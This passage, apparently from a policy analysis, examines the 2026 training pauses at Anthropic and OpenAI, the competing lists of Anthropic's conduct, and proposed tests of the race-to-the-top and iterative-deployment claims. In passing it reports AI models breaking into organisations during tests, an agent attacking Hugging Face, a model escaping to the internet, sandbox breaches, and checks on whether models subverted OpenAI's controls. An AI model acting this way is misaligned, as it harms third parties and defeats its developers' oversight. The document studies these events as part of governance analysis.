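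At the end of August, Anthropic also said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it announced the delay to its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and more secure model weights before it started pretraining, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A commenter on the post said that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

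#### How much the delays cost

Neither company has quantified its losses. OpenAI wrote in November that it had paused "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap.

METR's estimate makes the delay look smaller. If Anthropic develops models twice as fast as it did a year ago, a year with six weeks missing would still contain about 92 weeks of progress at the old speed. Even this calculation overstates the loss, because Anthropic has kept improving its existing models during the delay. A company can therefore make a real sacrifice and still develop models faster than it did before.

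Outsiders also have to take the delay on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates, which would be a good use of their access.

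The newsletter also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its stock market listing. The delay will therefore affect customers only months from now, if at all. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement. This is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because investors had known about the delay for a month and funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day.

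OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seems. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. It may therefore have had other uses for the chips it freed by stopping a training run. Nobody has shown that the shortage influenced OpenAI's decisions.

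### Two lists of Anthropic's conduct

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was. He listed nine things it had done in the past year that seemed to contradict its call to slow down. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange. The table groups Calvin's points by the answer Amodei gave.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
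|---|---|
| Designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before the call to slow down |
| Version 3.0 of the RSP; a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance with no binding rules on internal deployment | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, which Anthropic later retracted in part, blaming Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would have overridden much state law | Could have been handled better |

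Amodei argued that a list of the costly things Anthropic had done for safety in the same year would far outweigh Calvin's:

| What Amodei listed | The cost, by his account |
|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular |
| Very strict biological safeguards | Filters that block legitimate biologists, while competitors advertise looser ones |
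| Withholding Mythos-class models from general release between February and June | Probably much of a lead of several months |
| Asking in June for the government to have power to block releases | Intense attacks on the company |
| Its dispute with the US Department of War in February | Possible serious damage to the company |
| Supporting limits on exports of chips to China | Problems with industry partners it depends on |
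| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Significant short-term business |
| Long system cards and risk reports | A great deal of work |
| Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock |

The lists cover different things, so both can be accurate. Calvin's is mainly about how fast Anthropic is building AI and how it deals with legislators, while Amodei's is mainly about its public positions and the customers it turned away. Amodei acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his examples. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

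Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will pay for its principles, but parts of it are evidence against a race to the top. He says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic was the first frontier company to refuse sales to Chinese-controlled firms and is still the only one. Competitors have biological filters too, but some of them use the strictness of Anthropic's filters to win its customers, so the market rewards companies for being less careful than Anthropic. Filters spread when they were cheap, but the strictest version did not, as the adoption rule predicts.

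The remark about second place also sits badly with Amodei's November footnote, which concedes that a company further back keeps some of its influence.

Calvin's criticism may have had an effect. In October he objected to a draft bill that would have overridden state law, and on 30 November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than the federal government in most areas. Anthropic might have changed its position anyway, but that would be a notable shift to make in about a month.

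### What drove the costly steps

The companies' accidents explain most of the pauses. OpenAI paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face and in September after its model reached the internet. Anthropic paused in August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, too late to have caused either company's August pause.

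Public pressure probably contributed. Siddiqui reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause co-ordinated with rivals, after warnings from former researchers, resignations and the disclosures about sandbox breaches. That report appeared the day before Amodei's essay, so both companies were already considering a slowdown. The White House Accord came on 29 September, after OpenAI's second pause had begun, so it can't explain the decision to pause, although the threat of regulation may have mattered.

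Anthropic's six-week delay is the hardest step to attribute to an accident, because Amodei says that no incident caused it. Conviction is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Anthropic had asked the whole industry to slow down in September, so it would have looked hypocritical if it had carried on at full speed. Protecting the weights is also in its commercial interest, because they are its most valuable property. OpenAI had already paused twice by the time Anthropic disclosed the delay in October, so if a rival's example mattered at all, Anthropic may have been following OpenAI.

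To account for this, the adoption rule needs another term for what the company expects to lose if the danger is real. The rule now compares the gains from a practice only with its direct cost and the cost of delay. An agent that attacks another business can bring lawsuits, investigations and resignations. After July 2026 OpenAI had good reason to think that a second attack would be expensive, so pausing became worthwhile even if no candidate or customer noticed.

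This version of the rule predicts that companies will pay for protection against dangers that have already hurt them and neglect those that haven't. That is somewhat reassuring about escaping agents, which have caused several embarrassing but recoverable incidents, but less so about biological weapons or a model that conceals its aims, because the first serious accident might also be the worst.

Karnofsky's prediction holds in a narrow form. Frontier developers did slow down voluntarily, but mostly because of incidents or, in Anthropic's case, a new standard it set for itself. The closest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the company's framework did require stronger safeguards for Astra.

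### Calls for shared limits

After these experiences both companies asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among developers and government measures that change their incentives. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already argued in September that laboratories could not address the risks alone. Altman had told his staff and the public much the same. In April he wrote that there would be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

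The November proposals were more specific. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI also wants thresholds, but its November post left open who would enforce them. Webtekno highlighted this difference between the two, along with their different reasons for pausing.

These proposals imply that setting an example is not enough. OpenAI said it decided on its September pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Its case for shared rules follows from the adoption rule. In the invented example, a rival that pauses for three months earns $500 million in goodwill but loses $200 million in direct costs and $2 billion from delay. If an agreement made everyone else pause too and cut the cost of delay by 90%, the rival would come out $100 million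 ahead.

An agreement would work only if developers kept to it, however. Karnofsky doubts that developers face an ordinary co-ordination problem, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would fail, and only a law that covered every serious developer would work. That makes the lack of an enforcement plan a serious gap in OpenAI's proposal.

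Anthropic's own rules give a rough measure of how long it will wait when other developers don't have to. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from its 14-day wait.

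## What would show each claim to be false

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei calls Anthropic's 14-day wait an experiment. An experiment needs a result that would count as failure, which here could be that two weeks of safety work on a new model never reveals anything that changes how Anthropic uses it.

The two larger claims also need a description of what would show them to be false. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", but this is hard to assess unless someone describes what a bad record would look like. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it was open to being wrong about how AI progress would unfold, but did not say what would change its mind.

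A useful prediction has to be able to fail, and the main competing explanation has to predict something different. The prediction that other companies will publish safety frameworks is a poor test of the race to the top, because California's law would produce the same result.

### Predictions for each link

The table takes the links of both causal chains in order.

| Link | What the claim predicts | What would count against it | Data needed |
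|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradual release:** each step is small | The best public model stays close to the developer's best internal one | The gap grows with each release | Scores for both models on the same tests |
| Use reveals problems | Public use exposes serious faults that tests and staff missed | Nearly all serious faults appear before public release | A log of where each fault first appeared |
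| The developer repairs them | Harms found after one release are caught before the next | The same harms return in later models | Old failures, rerun on each new model |
| Society responds | Adaptation lags shorten with successive releases; domains exposed early are better defended than those exposed late | Lags stay the same or grow; late domains do just as well | Dates of exposure and of working defences |
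| Defences come before the danger | Defences hold against the first dangerous model | Serious harm comes first | Regular tests of defences against current models |
| **Race to the top:** one company goes first | The leader keeps practices that cost it money | The leader drops them when the cost rises | Dates, budgets and training schedules |
| Outsiders come to expect the practice | Adoption is stronger where candidates or customers can see the practice | Hidden practices spread just as fast | A survey of candidates and customers |
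| Rivals copy it | Rivals adopt after the leader and not together; costly practices spread too; withdrawal by the leader weakens others | Rivals move together after a law or accident; only cheap practices spread; rivals hold firm when the leader withdraws | Dated adoptions, their costs and rivals' internal records |
| Total risk falls | Copied safeguards make the whole industry's models harder to misuse | Copied safeguards fail as easily as none | The same attacks on every company's models |

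A shorter adaptation lag helps only if it shrinks faster than AI's doubling time. Suppose society takes 24 months to respond to one release, when capability doubles every 8 months, and 16 months to respond to a later release, when capability doubles every 4 months. The lag has fallen by a third in months but grown from 3 doublings to 4. A test of this link should therefore measure lags in doublings as well as months.

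Comparing domains is difficult because they differ in other ways, such as how easily people can undo a mistake. A fairer test would compare one domain across two groups of countries. If a developer launched a companion chatbot in ten countries six months before launching it in ten similar countries, researchers could compare the protections for teenagers a year after each launch. If the later countries did just as well by copying the earlier ones' rules, some people would still need to get the chatbot first, but most could wait.

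The prediction about withdrawal is already being tested. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. If the leader's example matters as much as Anthropic believes, some rival should have weakened a similar promise by, say, February 2027. OpenAI has so far mostly tightened its rules, but this counts only slightly against the claim because the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI its own reasons to be strict. A company that has had no such accident would be a better test.

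### Comparing staged and open releases

Researchers can compare two models of similar ability that developers released in different ways. In 2022 OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to users gradually, while Stability AI soon published the weights of Stable Diffusion. A study would first ask people to rate images without knowing which model made them, to check that the two models were about equally capable. It would then estimate how many harmful images people made with each model, and see which harms each developer had prevented in its next version.

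If gradual release works as claimed, DALL-E 2 should have done less harm per user than Stable Diffusion, and its successor should have had better fixes. If Stable Diffusion did no more harm per user, releasing DALL-E 2 in stages only delayed people's access.

Users can switch models, which makes the comparison difficult. Suppose 1,000 people want to make fake pictures to harass someone. DALL-E 2's restrictions stop 900 of them, but 600 of those switch to Stable Diffusion. Counting cases by model would make DALL-E 2 look six times safer (100 cases against 600). But 700 of the 1,000 people still made their pictures, so the restrictions prevented only 300 cases. Researchers would also have trouble counting the cases, because OpenAI could see what people made on its computers but nobody can see what they make on their own.

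The comparison also can't show whether gradual release helps society adapt. Both models reached the same public in the same year, so a new law or platform rule could be a response to either.

Restricted and open-weight hacking models allow a more current version of the test. In its October 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI says we are in a "defender's window", when AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. If so, organisations with early access to restricted models should repair more flaws than similar organisations without it, before open models catch up. But comparing members of Project Glasswing with everyone else would be misleading, because Anthropic chose organisations that already had good reasons to fix their software and often large budgets for doing so.

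A lottery would solve this when a programme has more suitable applicants than places. The developer could draw names, and researchers could compare how many serious flaws the chosen and unchosen organisations had fixed after 90 days. People may reasonably object to leaving a power company unprotected because it lost a draw. The developer could instead use the lottery to decide the order in which organisations join, so that everyone gets access within a few months.

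The study would have to count repairs, because attacks are too rare. By late September, there were known attacks on 2 flaws out of 300. Showing that early access halved that rate would take about 7,000 flaws in each group, using the standard 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

### Dating who followed whom

An event study compares what happens after an announcement with what happens in ordinary months. Economists use the method to measure how news affects share prices. Here, researchers would list safety practices, record when each company adopted each one, and check whether rivals were unusually likely to adopt a practice soon after the leader did.

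Some of the dates are easy to find. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its RSP three times between February and the end of May 2026, and it publishes the policy's history with a marked-up copy of each revision. OpenAI (2023) dated the first version of its Preparedness Framework 18 December.

Other dates are misleading. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay on 30 November, but Anthropic had disclosed it to investors five weeks earlier. A study that used the later date would miss any rival that reacted in between. OpenAI was probably already working on its proposed limits on superintelligence before Amodei's essay came out, because its October blueprint had promised to share concrete proposals for pacing the frontier soon. The limits look like a reply because OpenAI published them a few hours after the essay, according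 to InfoCom.

Companies can also look as if they are copying each other when they are responding to the same law. Anthropic had a separate framework for legal compliance by February 2026. OpenAI published its own, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. Both companies were complying with the same rules, so OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic.

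Like Anthropic, OpenAI claims credit for the spread of safety frameworks. In a March 2025 document, it says its Preparedness Framework became a leading model and helped inspire the commitments that companies signed in Seoul. Both companies may be partly right.

To avoid counting only successes, researchers should choose the list of practices before they look up any dates. The list should include less famous parts of the first RSP, such as its promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, which Williams and Freund mention. It could also include practices that are only now spreading, such as reporting how much AI speeds up a company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November does this and says that several other organisations have recently published work on it too. Recording who was first is easier now than it will be in three years, when several companies may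 claim to have led.

### What eight practices can prove

Suppose researchers choose eight practices and four companies, and predict in advance that one particular company will lead. They find that it was first with five of the eight. If all four companies were equally likely to be first each time, independently of the other practices, the probability that this company would be first with exactly *k* of them is

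C(8, *k*) × (1/4)^*k* × (3/4)^(8 − *k*)

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* practices from eight. This gives 2.31 per cent for five practices, 0.38 for six, 0.04 for seven and almost nothing for eight. Chance alone would therefore make the company first with five or more practices about 2.7 per cent of the time.

That figure holds only if the researchers named the company in advance. If they looked at the dates and then picked whichever company had led most often, the right figure is the probability that any of the four would lead on five or more, which is four times as high, about 10.9 per cent.

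The result also depends heavily on individual judgments. If the researchers changed their minds about one practice, the company would have been first with four practices, and chance would produce four or more about 11.4 per cent of the time. They could easily disagree about safeguards against biological weapons, because the answer depends on which safeguards count.

Even a convincing result would show only that the company tended to adopt practices first. It might have more safety staff than its rivals, have models that reach each level of danger earlier, or answer government requests faster. In any of these cases, its rivals could have adopted the same practices on the same dates without it.

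To test for copying, researchers need to know what rivals did after the leader adopted a practice. Suppose that each of three rivals has a 10 per cent chance of adopting each practice in an ordinary three-month period. With eight practices there are 24 chances, so we would expect about 2.4 adoptions by coincidence in the three months after the leader's move. Seven would be hard to explain that way, because coincidence would produce seven or more only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

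If all three rivals adopted one of those practices just before a government deadline, excluding that practice would leave four adoptions from 21 chances. Coincidence would produce that result about 15 per cent of the time, so one such deadline could remove most of the evidence for copying. In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because the rivals watch one another as well as the leader.

### Asking people who declined an offer

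Amodei's account of recruiting is easier to test than most of the race-to-the-top claim, because a researcher can ask people why they chose their jobs. An independent researcher could survey everyone who had offers from at least two frontier developers in the same year, including those who turned Anthropic down. The researcher should collect their reasons anonymously, before mentioning safety. Respondents could then choose between pairs of hypothetical offers that differ in salary, role and safety practices, which would help estimate how much pay they would give up for each practice.

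The anonymous survey should also ask people what they told the company they rejected, to test Mowshowitz's worry that rivals get an exaggerated picture. Suppose that out of 100 people who rejected a rival, 40 told it that a safety practice was the reason, but only 15 listed that practice among their top two reasons in the survey. The rival would have heard about the practice from nearly three times as many people as ranked it that highly.

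Amodei's mechanism could still work in that case, because rivals act on what they hear, but it would be fragile. The survey would be evidence against his claim if pay and colleagues explained nearly every choice and few people had mentioned safety to the companies they rejected. The test would also need rivals' recruiting records, to show whether those companies became more interested in a practice after candidates cited safety.

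### Forecasts made before a release

After a release, a company can easily claim to have learned things it could never have predicted. A forecast dated before the release would show whether it was really surprised. OpenAI reported being surprised by how people misused GPT-3, and that claim would be easier to judge if the company had listed the misuses it feared, with probabilities, in June 2020.

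OpenAI already has much of what it needs to test whether it learns about its next model from public use of the current one. Its 2023 framework lists forecasting among the ways it would handle catastrophic risks, it consulted forecasters before releasing GPT-4, and it recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance.

Before a release, three teams would estimate the probability of each harm on the same list over the following 90 days. One team would see only the new model's laboratory tests. A second would also see records of how employees had used the previous model, and the third would see all of that plus records of public use. Researchers would score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a harm occurred, a forecast of 80 per cent would score 0.04 and a forecast of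 50 per cent would score 0.25.

If the team with the public records did no better than the team with only the employees' records, public release would have taught the developer little it could use. If it did much better, especially on serious harms, that would be stronger evidence for iterative deployment than anything OpenAI has published.

The scoring would have to count attempts the developer blocked. Otherwise a team that predicted a harm, and so helped to prevent it, would seem wrong. The developer should also deposit the forecasts with an outside evaluator instead of publishing them at once, because a list of likely attacks would help attackers.

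Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI works in a similar way. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo has named four claims to assess, including that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Any of these could prove false, and Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

### How both claims have widened

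The 2023 version of OpenAI's claim required public release, or something close to it, because people and institutions were supposed to experience AI for themselves. The term "iterative deployment" has since stretched to cover release only to trusted users and, by July 2026, a trial among OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a formal stage before release.

Developers can learn from using a model internally, which is their half of the claim. OpenAI's most alarming failures in 2026 appeared in tests or among its staff, so it makes sense to look there first. But people outside the company can't adapt to a model they have never used. If internal use counts as iterative deployment, OpenAI can cite the strategy whether it releases a model or withholds it, and neither decision would count against the claim. OpenAI could avoid this by splitting the claim in two, with one part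 about what developers learn from limited use and another about how public use prepares society.

OpenAI's position has become easier to test in one respect. In 2023 it promised to change course if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it gave no threshold. OpenAI now describes a model at its Critical cyber level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Outsiders can dispute whether a model meets that description and check whether OpenAI restricts the ones that do.

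The race-to-the-top claim has broadened in a different way. Amodei writes in his November footnote that the race works "to some extent" even without the lead. Taken literally, any influence would satisfy this, so a critic could no longer refute the claim by showing that Anthropic's influence fell sharply when it fell behind. The footnote is unlikely to be an evasion, because it also weakens Anthropic's argument for staying in front. The company's history supports it too, since Anthropic published the RSP about six months before it first advertised a model as better than GPT-4. The claim would become testable again if Amodei said roughly how much influence a company keeps in second place.

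Version 3.0 of the RSP narrowed the claim by turning the most expensive safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. A supporter of the new version could accept that expensive practices don't spread by example, since law is supposed to deal with those. Anthropic seems to have learned from experience, because it explained publicly which parts of its theory had failed. The narrower claim would still be false if cheap, visible practices stopped spreading where no law requires them.

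### What the developers could commit to in advance

Altman promised in April 2026 that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. The company could start by publishing marked-up copies showing each change, as Anthropic does with the RSP. Before each release, it could say what it expects to learn from the public that it could not learn from staff and trusted users, and what finding would make it withdraw the model.

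OpenAI could also define how to measure the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, which it wrote in 2023 should increase. According to its November figures, the agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, and the number of weeks researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. These figures don't give the ratio, because weeks of work measure effort rather than progress in safety. OpenAI would have to choose a measure of safety, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that its monitors catch, and report it for each new model.

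Anthropic could publish a list of practices it expects rivals to copy in the next year, naming the companies and approximate dates. The list should also include practices it expects rivals to ignore, so that readers can judge whether it understands its own influence. It could also give METR the planned dates of its training runs in advance, so that outsiders could verify a delay. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development. METR could use those records to check whether Anthropic had cut safety testing short because of a rival's launch.

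Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Anthropic could name two or three findings that would lead it to conclude this, and METR's staff at the company could then look for them.
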